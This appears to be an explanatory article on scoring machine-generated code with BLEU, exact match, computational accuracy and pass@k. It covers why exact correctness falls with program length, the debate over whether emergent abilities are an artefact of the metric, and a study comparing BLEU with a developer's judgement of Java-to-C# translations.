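# Computational accuracy and BLEU as measures of generated code, and why exact correctness falls with program length

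## What BLEU and computational accuracy compute

Computational accuracy and BLEU both evaluate code that a language model has written or translated by comparing it with a reference, a program that does the job correctly. Computational accuracy is the share of generated programs that give the same output as the reference on every test input. BLEU compares the text of the two programs without running them. It is a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the generated text also appears in the reference, counted in short sequences of tokens. A token is the smallest unit into which code splits, such as a keyword, a name or an operator.

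BLEU and computational accuracy often give conflicting results, especially for longer programs. One wrong token can break a program of any length, but it barely lowers the BLEU score of a long one because it is a small part of the text. How much this matters for judging a model depends on what each measure is based on.

Both measures are used because people cannot read code as fast as models produce it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, by sampling 200 programs for each of 164 problems, a total of 32,800 programs for one model at one setting. Machine translation researchers had faced the same problem with translations two decades earlier, and they developed BLEU to get around it.

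### BLEU

BLEU is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", meaning a stand-in for the human judge. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues devised it at IBM (*BLEU*, 2002), where developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes but a round of human evaluation could take weeks or months. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, so they needed a numerical measure of that closeness.

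The Python line `return (a + b) // 2` splits into eight tokens: `return`, `(`, `a`, `+`, `b`, `)`, `//` and `2`. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so the line has eight 1-grams, seven 2-grams, six 3-grams and five 4-grams. If this line is the reference, a candidate's precision for a given n is the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that occur anywhere in the line.

Plain precision has a loophole. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" has a 1-gram precision of 7/7, since every one of its words occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues closed the loophole by clipping: an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision drops to 2/7. With clipping, the precision for n-grams g is

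$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in candidate}}$$

BLEU computes this precision for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and combines the four values by their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. It uses a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows, so the large 1-gram value would dominate an ordinary average. IBM researchers chose the limit of 4 without code in mind, because it gave the best correlation with human ratings of English translations, with 3 and 5 close behind.

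Precision also takes no account of what a candidate leaves out. The two-word candidate "of the" scores 2/2 and 1/1 against any sentence that contains it. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. With c for the candidate's length in tokens and r for the reference's,

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

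BLEU needs no separate penalty for overlong candidates, because their surplus n-grams already lower the precision. Scores originally ran from 0 to 1, and multiplying them by 100 became common later. *TensorBLEU* (2025), a tool for scoring single sentences while a model is still in training, still uses the original formula.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. They summed the clipped counts and the total n-gram counts over all the sentences before dividing, so a test set has one p₁, one p₂ and so on, and one brevity penalty. They warned that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. A system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia" scores much lower on the longer n-grams, even though its translation is correct. They argued that such accidents cancel out when one compares systems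 over many sentences, with references by several translators of different styles.

BLEU did reasonably well on prose in its creators' own trial. Ten native speakers of English rated the output of three commercial translation programs and two human translators, and BLEU correlated with their ratings at 0.99. It correlated at 0.96 with the ratings of ten native speakers of Chinese. These correlations rest on only five data points, and a high correlation was easier to get because the two humans scored far above the machines. But BLEU also ranked the two closest machines in the same order as the judges did. Even the humans got low BLEU scores. The better of the two, a native speaker of English, scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. The scores were low because good translators seldom choose the same words, and they rose with more references because each one gives a translation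 more chances to match.

BLEU's geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero, so a candidate that shares no 4-gram with the reference scores 0 whatever else it shares. This happens often when short programs are scored one by one, but almost never when counts are pooled over a large test set. The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares several smoothing methods.

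"BLEU" is thus more a family of measures than a single one. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one translation system under several common ways of splitting text into tokens and got results up to 1.8 points apart, more than many of the improvements that papers report. The effect can be much larger for short pieces of code. Suppose the reference is `return (a + b) // 2` and the candidate is `return (a + b) / 2`. BLEU is 70.7 if the scorer treats `//` as one token and 79.7 if it splits `//` into two slashes. A tokenizer made for the programming language keeps `//` as one token and also prevents stray spaces and blank lines from affecting the score.

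### Exact match, computational accuracy and pass@k

The simplest alternative to BLEU is exact match, the share of candidates that are identical to the reference token for token. It gives no partial credit. Like BLEU, it is an overlap score, a score that depends only on how closely the candidate resembles the reference.

Computational accuracy instead depends on how the code behaves when run. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, along with TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. For each function, they wrote a script that contains the reference in the target language and a slot for the model's translation. The script runs both on ten random inputs and compares the results. Whole numbers must be the same, decimal numbers must agree within a relative tolerance, and if a function returns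 nothing but changes its arguments, the script compares the changed arguments. A translation that differs from the reference on even one of the ten inputs counts as wrong, as does one that does not compile.

What one would like to know is functional correctness, whether the program behaves as it should on all inputs. Ten inputs can only estimate that. Still, the measures stand in a fixed order. If the reference is correct and always gives the same output for the same input, a program identical to it is functionally correct, and a functionally correct program passes every test. So

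$$\text{exact match} \;\le\; \text{functional correctness} \;\le\; \text{computational accuracy}$$

for any set of programs, where the middle term is the share that are truly correct. Exact match errs on the low side and computational accuracy on the high side, the latter by as much as the tests are incomplete. BLEU has no place in this chain. A set of programs with a high BLEU score can have any number of correct ones in it, including none.

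Pass@k also runs the code, but it allows a model several attempts. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over the problems. With k = 1 and tests that compare outputs with a reference, it is computational accuracy again. The obvious way to measure it is to sample k programs per problem and count the problems where one passes, but the result then varies a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead sample a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

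$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. If n = 10, c = 3 of those samples pass, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs and 21 ways to choose five that all fail. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

The formula with binomial coefficients gives an unbiased estimate of pass@5. Any five of the ten samples are five independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵, where p is the model's true success rate. The fraction 21/252 is the share of the 252 possible choices of five samples in which all five failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)⁵. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler calculation, which uses the observed pass rate of three in ten to get 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, gives results that are too low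 on average. It would be right if 0.3 were the true success rate, but 0.3 is an estimate from ten samples. When such an estimate is too low, it reduces the calculated pass@5 by more than an estimate equally far too high would raise it.

Pass@k is the success rate of a user who can pick a correct program out of k samples, which takes tests or something as good as tests. For a user who accepts the first suggestion in an editor, the success rate is pass@1, so pass@k for large k overstates how well the model works for them.

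### One function scored by each measure

The line with a single slash is a real mistake that TransCoder made. Lachaux and colleagues gave it a C++ function that returns `(a + b) / 2` for two whole numbers, and it copied the slash into its Python translation. In C++, a slash between whole numbers discards the remainder, but in Python `(2 + 3) / 2` is 2.5, and a programmer who wants 2 has to write `//`.

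The table shows scores for that candidate and three others against the reference `return (a + b) // 2`, each treated as a test set of one, without smoothing. The second candidate, `return a + b >> 1`, is correct because Python does the addition first, and `>> 1` then shifts the binary digits of the sum one place to the right, which halves it and rounds down. The third swaps `a` and `b`. The last breaks off in the middle.

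| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU | Same outputs as the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return (a + b) / 2` | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 70.7 | no |
| `return a + b >> 1` | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0.717 | 0 | yes |
| `return (b + a) // 2` | 8/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| `return (a +` | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.368 | 36.8 | no, it does not run |

In the first row, one of the eight 1-grams and two each of the 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams contain the wrong slash, so they don't match the reference. The product of the four precisions is 1/4, and its fourth root is 0.707. In the second and third rows, the candidates share no 4-gram with the reference, so the product is zero.

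BLEU gives high scores to near misses, which may be worthless in code, and low scores to correct programs written differently from the reference. Lachaux and colleagues give both failures as their reason for running the code. Chen and colleagues consider the second more fundamental, since any program has a large and irregular set of equivalents that comparison with one text cannot cover. Exact match has only the second failure, and it rejects all four candidates, including the two correct ones.

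The zeros arise partly because very short lines are being scored without smoothing. A common smoothing method adds one to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄. This raises the score of the correct `return a + b >> 1` from 0 to 30.6, but it also raises the score of the line with the wrong slash from 70.7 to 74.8. The broken-off fragment stays at 36.8, so it still scores higher than the correct line.

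Pooling also makes the scores less extreme without fixing the problem. If the first two candidates made up a whole test set, their pooled precisions would be 11/14, 7/12, 5/10 and 3/8, with a brevity penalty of 0.867, for a BLEU score of 46.9. The average of their separate scores is 35.4, so it matters which of the two a paper reports. Computational accuracy for the pair is 50%, close to the pooled BLEU score, but nearly all of that BLEU score comes from the program that does not work.

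More references would help, as they did for human translators. If `return a + b >> 1` were one of the references, it would score 100. But code test sets seldom have more than one reference per problem, and the effects of style cancel out between two systems only if neither is closer to the reference's style. A model that habitually writes `>> 1` loses points on every such line.

Running the candidates settles each case only if the tests expose any errors. The candidate with the wrong slash gives the right answer whenever a + b is even, because Python treats 2.0 and 2 as equal. If odd and even sums are equally likely, a single random test would miss the error half the time, and ten would all miss it about once in a thousand. Most bugs are harder to catch than this one, and incomplete tests are the weak point of every execution-based score.

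Computational accuracy also treats the reference's output as correct, even when the original program returns something else. For a sum of −3, the C++ original returns −1 because C++ integer division rounds towards zero, while the Python reference rounds down and returns −2. A translation faithful to the C++ would fail on that input.

Running code also takes more setup than comparing text, because it requires tests, an environment in which the program can run, and protection against harm from an unknown program. This is probably part of the reason BLEU is still widely used. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) counted the measures in 57 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 24 of them, CodeBLEU (a variant that also compares program structure) in 18, computational accuracy in 17, exact match in 10 and pass@k in 5. But in *Guidelines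 for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) call BLEU's validity for code "debatable", recommend standard measures such as pass@k for code generation, and say researchers should not choose a measure only because earlier papers used it.

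## Why length lowers exact correctness and leaves BLEU almost unchanged

A language model writes a program one token at a time. The per-token error rate, e, is the chance that any one token is wrong, given that those before it are right. In the simplest model of what happens, e is the same for every token, and a program of L tokens comes out wholly right with probability

$$P(\text{all right}) = (1-e)^L$$

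If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole program is correct is 90% for 10 tokens, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. Exact correctness falls even though the model is as accurate at the 500th token as at the first, because a single wrong token makes the whole program wrong.

For an even chance of success, e has to be about 0.69/L, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A 100-token program needs an error rate of one token in 145, and a 500-token program one in 720. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the probability of getting each step right. For even odds, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps,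 but it doubles the length of task the model can complete.

### BLEU under the same errors

Suppose that the model only replaces tokens and never adds or drops any, so the brevity penalty is 1. Suppose also that a wrong token never happens to complete an n-gram found elsewhere in the reference. Then an n-gram matches only if all n of its tokens are right, which has probability (1−e)ⁿ. This contains no L. A longer program has more n-grams that match, but it also has more n-grams in total, and precision is the ratio of the two. Over a large test set the four precisions settle near (1−e), (1−e)², (1−e)³ and (1−e)⁴, so

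$$\text{BLEU} \approx 100\left[(1-e)^{1+2+3+4}\right]^{1/4} = 100\,(1-e)^{2.5}$$

At an error rate of 1%, BLEU is 97.5 whether the programs have 50 tokens or 5,000. It is about as strict as an exact-match test on a fragment of 2.5 tokens.

The result is different if the number of errors stays fixed instead of the rate. One wrong token in the middle of a program spoils one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, so the precision for each n is

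$$p_n = 1 - \frac{n}{L-n+1}$$

With one wrong token near the middle of the program, BLEU is 85.8 for 20 tokens, 97.4 for 100 and 99.5 for 500. If the wrong token is a `<` where the reference has `>`, the program may be broken whatever its length.

| Tokens | Wrong tokens expected at e = 1% | Wholly right at e = 1% | BLEU at e = 1% | BLEU with one wrong token in the middle | e needed for even odds |
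|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 97.5 | 65.8 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% | 97.5 | 85.8 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 97.5 | 97.4 | 0.69% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 97.5 | 99.5 | 0.14% |

Other overlap scores average over the parts of a program similarly. *NL2Scratch* (Do, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs in Scratch, a block-based teaching language. Token overlap was above 0.93, but perfect agreement in meaning was rare, and the gap between the two widened on longer programs.

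### Where BLEU does depend on length

The formula works poorly for very short outputs. In a seven-token line, all four 4-grams contain the middle token, so one error there reduces the unsmoothed score to zero. A three-token program has no 4-grams and usually scores zero even if it is identical to the reference. Smoothing reduces this problem, but it has less effect on longer programs. Adding one to the counts for 2-grams and longer raises the score of the 20-token program with one error from 85.8 to 86.5, and that of the 500-token program by less than 0.01.

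Long programs also get more credit by chance. Clipping prevents most of this, but if a model writes an `i` in the wrong place and omits one elsewhere, the misplaced `i` can still count as a match because BLEU does not depend on position. The more errors a program contains, the more often they offset each other. A candidate written independently of the reference gains even more from length, because a long reference contains most of the common sequences, such as `i = 0`, that any program is likely to use.

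Truncation can lower BLEU substantially. The brevity penalty depends only on the ratio of output length to reference length, so stopping halfway multiplies the score by 0.368 whatever the program's length. But a model with a fixed output limit cuts off a larger share of a longer program. With a limit of 512 tokens and no other errors, a 600-token program would score 84.2 and a 1,024-token program 36.8, though neither truncated output is likely to run. When BLEU is computed over the whole test set, overlong outputs elsewhere can offset the missing text, because the penalty compares only the total lengths.

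Pooling also gives long programs more weight in BLEU. In a test set of nine 20-token programs and one 500-token program, the long one supplies about three quarters of the n-grams but counts for a tenth of computational accuracy. A model that gets the long program right and fails all nine short ones with one wrong token each would have a pooled BLEU score of about 97 and a computational accuracy of 10%.

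### How real errors bend the curve

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the formula (1−e)^L to argue that models that write token by token cannot stay correct over long outputs. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues object that real errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. They are right about the errors, but the effect on how correctness falls with length depends on the way the errors are uneven.

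Errors in code come in clusters. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined 557 wrong programs by six models from 2022 and 2023 and repaired them by hand. Most of the faults covered several lines. More than half of the programs needed over 200 edits, and only about a sixth needed 50 or fewer. GPT-4 failed least often of the six, but its failed programs and those of GPT-3.5 were further from correct than the other models' were.

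For a given average error rate, exact correctness falls more slowly with program length when errors are clustered. If 1% of tokens are wrong but the errors come in runs of ten, a run begins at one token in a thousand. The chance that a 100-token program has no errors is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, compared with 37% with independent errors. BLEU also rises slightly, from 97.5 to 98.9, because neighbouring errors fall in many of the same n-grams.

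Errors can also cluster in particular programs. Suppose that a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-token programs are correct, and at 500 tokens the share is still 50%. The curve levels off at the share of tasks on which the model makes no errors. Any variation in e between programs of the same length raises the share that are correct, because a lower error rate increases the chance of a correct program by more than an equally higher one reduces it.

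Variation between the tokens of one program matters much less. Arbuzov and colleagues divide tokens into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest, which local syntax nearly determines:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here n is the total number of tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary prose are key tokens. If each key token has a 10% chance of being wrong and the others are always right, a 100-token text is entirely correct with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the same average number of errors were spread evenly over all 100 tokens, the probability would be 40%.

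Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by also assuming that key tokens become rarer as texts grow. If k rises with the logarithm of length, correctness falls as a power of length, and if k stops growing, correctness stops falling. They base this on a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. Part of their evidence is that the share of key tokens is small and stable, but a stable share means that k grows in proportion to length, so correctness again falls exponentially. A limit on k seems less plausible for code than for an essay with one argument, because long programs keep adding conditions, calls and indices.

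Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, found a similar concentration in code. They call a token critical if the model's first choice for it is wrong, if the model is very uncertain about it, or if later tokens draw heavily on it. In four open models, 5% to 11% of tokens met this definition. In one example, a function should remove the oldest item from a cache, but the model wrote `self` instead of `next`, and the rest of the function then carried out the wrong operation. The definition is only a proxy for importance, because they did not change the tokens one at a time and run the resulting code.

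Many departures from the reference do no harm. If a share q of them are fatal errors, meaning that they change what the program does or stop it from running, the chance of a working program is

$$P(\text{works}) = (1-qe)^L$$

With e = 1% and q = 0.2, 82% of 100-token programs work and 37% of 500-token ones do. This is the same curve stretched to five times the length. BLEU doesn't depend on q, so it stays at 97.5. The correction for harmless departures can be large. Lachaux and colleagues found that only 3.1% of TransCoder's Java translations from C++ were identical to the reference, while 60.9% gave the right outputs. Harmless departures can even lower BLEU more than fatal ones. Calling a variable `total` instead of `sum` removes n-gram matches at every use, but a wrong comparison sign removes them in only one place.

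An early mistake can cause later ones, as in the cache example. This doesn't change the formula for exact correctness, because e is the error rate after a correct beginning, and a program with one fatal error has already failed. But the later mistakes do lower BLEU. If nothing after the first error matched the reference, an error rate of 1% would give a BLEU score of 94 at 10 tokens, 62 at 100 and 19 at 500. Real programs overlap more with the reference, since brackets, keywords and variable names still match, but BLEU stays flat as programs get longer only if errors remain local.

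Sinha and colleagues tested how earlier errors affect later ones in a task much simpler than coding. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected.

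Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors. If the same holds for code, the per-token error rate e rises with length, and exact correctness falls faster than it would if e were constant. For example, if e is 0.1% in a 10-token program, 1% in a 100-token program and 5% in a 500-token program, the chance of an entirely correct program falls from 99% to 37% to almost zero. BLEU also falls, from 99.8 to 97.5 to 88.0.

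Longer programs may also fail more often because they solve harder problems. Wang and colleagues found that, for all six of their models, the failed tasks had longer descriptions and longer correct solutions than the solved ones. A constant error rate per token would also produce more failures on long programs, so the types of failure are better evidence. Where the correct solution had more than 12 lines, 56% of the failed attempts were what they call garbage code, such as a function that just returns an empty list. A model that writes this has failed to work out what the task requires, rather than getting an occasional token wrong.

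Clustered errors and harmless departures make correctness fall more slowly with length, while growing difficulty makes it fall faster. These effects can partly cancel, so a measured decline that looks exponential does not prove that errors are independent. This pattern applies to programs written in a single pass, and a model that can test and repair its code has more chances to get it right.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

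The same formula affects how progress looks from one model to the next. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per token as the last, and the test consists of 200-token programs.

| Per-token error rate | Wholly right | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.03% | 90.3 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 95.1 |
| 1% | 13% | 97.5 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 98.8 |
| 0.25% | 61% | 99.4 |

Errors halve steadily from one model to the next, but the two measures reflect this differently. Exact correctness is very low for the first two models and then rises rapidly, while most of the improvement in BLEU comes in the first two steps, when almost no programs work.

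This matters for a dispute about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Three-digit addition is a typical example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answer has three digits and the errors are independent, accuracy per digit is 22%, 43% and 93%, which is a much steadier rise.

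Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this into a general explanation. They start from the finding that a model's average loss per token, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, falls smoothly as models grow. With N for the number of parameters and c and α for constants, they write the loss as (N/c)^α, where α is negative. The chance of a correct answer of L tokens is then

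$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^L$$

Schaeffer and colleagues use the same (1−e)^L model, with an error rate e that depends on the language model's size. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but assume independence as an approximation. They contrast accuracy with token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. Edit distance grows roughly in proportion to the error rate, so it should fall smoothly as language models get larger.

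They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size, but the edit distance of the same answers improved gradually. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts. Accuracy that low doesn't show up on small test sets. With 164 problems and one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 0.6%, so a model that succeeds 0.03% of the time will almost always score zero.

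They also looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claims came from two measures: exact string match, and a multiple-choice score that is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. They also produced apparent jumps on purpose in image classifiers. The classifiers improved smoothly on single images, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when an attempt counted only if every image in a set was right.

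In simulations with targets of 8 to 20 tokens, they found that BLEU also drops sharply when the error rate rises slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%, so it is not perfectly smooth by their standard. This fits the exponent of 2.5, which predicts a drop from 88 to 77. The same rise would lower exact correctness on 20 tokens from 36% to 12%, so BLEU is still much closer to the smooth measures.

### Replies to the mirage argument

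Berti and colleagues question whether the smooth measure, edit distance, tracks the ability at all. If the right sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the edit distance is one token, but the answer is off by 7,000. BLEU has the same weakness with code. They also point out that some of the curves Schaeffer and colleagues present as smooth use a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. And they list tasks where scores with partial credit jumped too. One is translation from French to English, where BLEU jumped, so the length of the output cannot be the whole explanation there.

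Answer length cannot explain a threshold in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tracked their results on two large examinations, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the threshold is not purely an artefact of scoring, although accuracy rose gradually after it rather than suddenly.

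Chance in training is another explanation for sudden jumps in performance as models get larger. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and tested them on additions longer than any in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data, yet at many sizes they split into a group that had learned to handle the longer sums and a group that had not. The probability of success rose smoothly with model size. But researchers usually train one model per size, so they see a jump when the model at one size fails and the model at the next size succeeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, a continuous counterpart of the rule that one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The same kind of variation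 makes exact correctness level off when a model has mastered only some of its tasks.

Some papers still report sudden changes under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes abrupt shifts during training in several such measures at once, including vocabulary and word length. But according to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. That result averages over many different models, so it does not rule out jumps in individual ones.

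Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, treat real and apparent jumps as two cases of one inequality. In their theory, a model's shortfall from full confidence in an answer shrinks as a power α of the model's scale. If an answer has k parts and all must be right, each part's shortfall must be about k times smaller, so the scale needed to pass a given threshold grows by a factor of k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, an answer with ten times as many parts would need a hundred times the scale. In the small group of current models they examined, exact scores stayed near zero until one model passed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly, as the theory predicted.

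By late 2026 the mirage argument was seen as a partial explanation for reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some of them, but that others appear in continuous measures and in the models' internal representations. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump with a continuous score, separately for easy and hard questions and with different prompts.

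An all-or-nothing score suits code because a program that is 99% right may be useless. A rise from 2% to 37% working programs therefore matters to the people who use them, even if the error rate has only halved twice. Predicting such a rise requires a measure that changes earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures for forecasting, and BLEU is a possible candidate because it improves while exact correctness is still near zero. However, it penalizes differences from the reference equally whether or not they break the program, and it has almost no room left to rise by the time most programs work.

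## Java methods translated to C#, and overlap scores tested against human judgement

The calculations so far use invented errors. Real translations contain both harmless rewordings and errors that break the program, and BLEU's usefulness depends on the proportion of each. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, compared BLEU with a developer's opinion of the same code. They knew of no earlier comparison of this kind, although researchers had been using BLEU on translated code for years.

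### BLEU and one developer's scores

Tran and colleagues took nine open-source projects, such as the search library Lucene, that programmers had written in Java and then ported to C# by hand. They paired methods (functions that belong to a class) that had the same signature and were in corresponding places in the two versions, which gave 34,209 pairs. They trained three systems on nine tenths of the pairs at a time and used them to translate the rest. lpSMT translates code phrase by phrase, as older translation programs did with prose. mppSMT translates each syntactic unit, such as a loop or a call, and then assembles the pieces. GNMT is Google's neural translation system.

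For each system, a developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages judged 375 randomly chosen translations beside the Java original and the hand-written C# reference. The developer gave a 4 if the translation did the same as the reference, a 3 if it had faults but was worth fixing, a 2 if undecided, a 1 if only parts were usable, and a 0 if it was useless. Including some further comparisons, this came to 2,250 scores in about 45 hours, or about 72 seconds each.

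They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if BLEU and the developer rank the translations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.523 for mppSMT, 0.570 for lpSMT and 0.658 for GNMT. Among lpSMT's translations with a BLEU score of 75, the developer's scores ranged from 1 to 4. Among the mppSMT translations that the developer gave full marks, BLEU ranged from 50 to 100. Chen and colleagues later found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs written by Codex also overlapped.

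One of lpSMT's failures was a constructor that calls the parent class's constructor with its own arguments. C# requires this call before the opening brace of the body, as in `base(ta, initialSize) {}`. lpSMT produced `base(ta {, initialSize) ; }`, with the brace in the middle of the call. This does not compile, but its BLEU score is 67.3.

In the opposite case, mppSMT's translation looped over a list by index, where the reference looped over the items directly. The developer gave the translation full marks, but its BLEU score was 40. Some of the lost points were due to spacing, because the scorer counted `IsSimilar(` as one token and `IsSimilar (` as two.

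### The same BLEU score for scrambled code

BLEU depends on the order of tokens within an n-gram, but not on the order of the n-grams. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with the reference "A B C D" and the candidates "A B E C D" and "C D E A B". In each candidate, four of the five 1-grams and two of the four 2-grams ("A B" and "C D") appear in the reference, but none of the 3-grams do. Both candidates therefore have a BLEU score of 63.2 when it is calculated only up to 2-grams. But if "A B" opens a file, "E" reads it and "C D" closes it, the second candidate closes the file before opening it.

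The same can be done to almost any imperfect candidate. If we cut it wherever two neighbouring tokens form a 2-gram that the reference lacks, no matching n-gram crosses a cut, so rearranging the pieces cannot lose a match. "A B E C D" has two cuts, which split it into three pieces that can go in six orders. Two of these orders put "A B" directly before "C D" and score higher. The other four, including the original, score the same.

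Tran and colleagues rearranged mppSMT's output in this way and treated the result as a rival system, p-mppSMT. The method with the loop now began `public bool } String name )`. The two systems had the same average BLEU score, but the developer's average score, rescaled so that 1 is full marks, was 0.88 for mppSMT and 0.62 for p-mppSMT. That is a fall of about one point on the original scale of 0 to 4. The average probably did not fall further partly because a translation identical to the reference has no cuts and so stays intact.

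### How far the study can be trusted

The scrambled system proves that BLEU can miss a large difference in quality, but not that it often does so between real systems, which don't shuffle their output. A compiler would also reject most of the shuffled code. Tran and colleagues also compared real systems and concluded that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better human score, but the scrambled system is their main evidence.

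They call correlations of 0.52 to 0.66 weak, but "moderate" would be fairer, since BLEU scores were informative about which translations the developer preferred. They also chose lpSMT and mppSMT expecting BLEU to misjudge them, which may have made the correlations lower than usual. Another possible reason is that most of mppSMT's translations were good. Its average score was 0.914 in a comparison of the three real systems, which left few differences for BLEU to detect. GNMT had the lowest average, 0.714, and the highest correlation.

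With a single judge, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from BLEU and how much from inconsistent judging. The scale also mixes correctness with willingness to reuse the code. An average of 0.75 could mean that every translation is broken but worth fixing, or that three quarters are perfect and the rest useless. Computational accuracy would be 0% in the first case and 75% in the second.

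The developer may have missed errors as well. A program could build syntax trees, which record how the parts of the code nest, for only 123 of lpSMT's 375 translations. Yet lpSMT's average score was 0.879. If all 123 had earned the full 4 points and all the others 3, the average would have been only 0.832. So at least 70 translations without a syntax tree must have received full marks. Either the tree-building program rejected valid code, or the developer overlooked syntax errors.

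Tran and colleagues did not run the translations or sort them by length. Their results show that BLEU and human judgement diverge on real code, but not whether they diverge more on longer methods.

### RUBY, CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU

Tran and colleagues proposed RUBY, a replacement for BLEU that compares programs at one of three levels. The text level counts the token edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. The tree level counts edits to the syntax tree. The graph level counts edits to a program dependence graph, which links each statement to the statements that use its result or run only if its condition holds. The two versions of the loop have different text but equivalent graphs. RUBY uses graphs if it can build them for both programs, then falls back to trees, and then to text.

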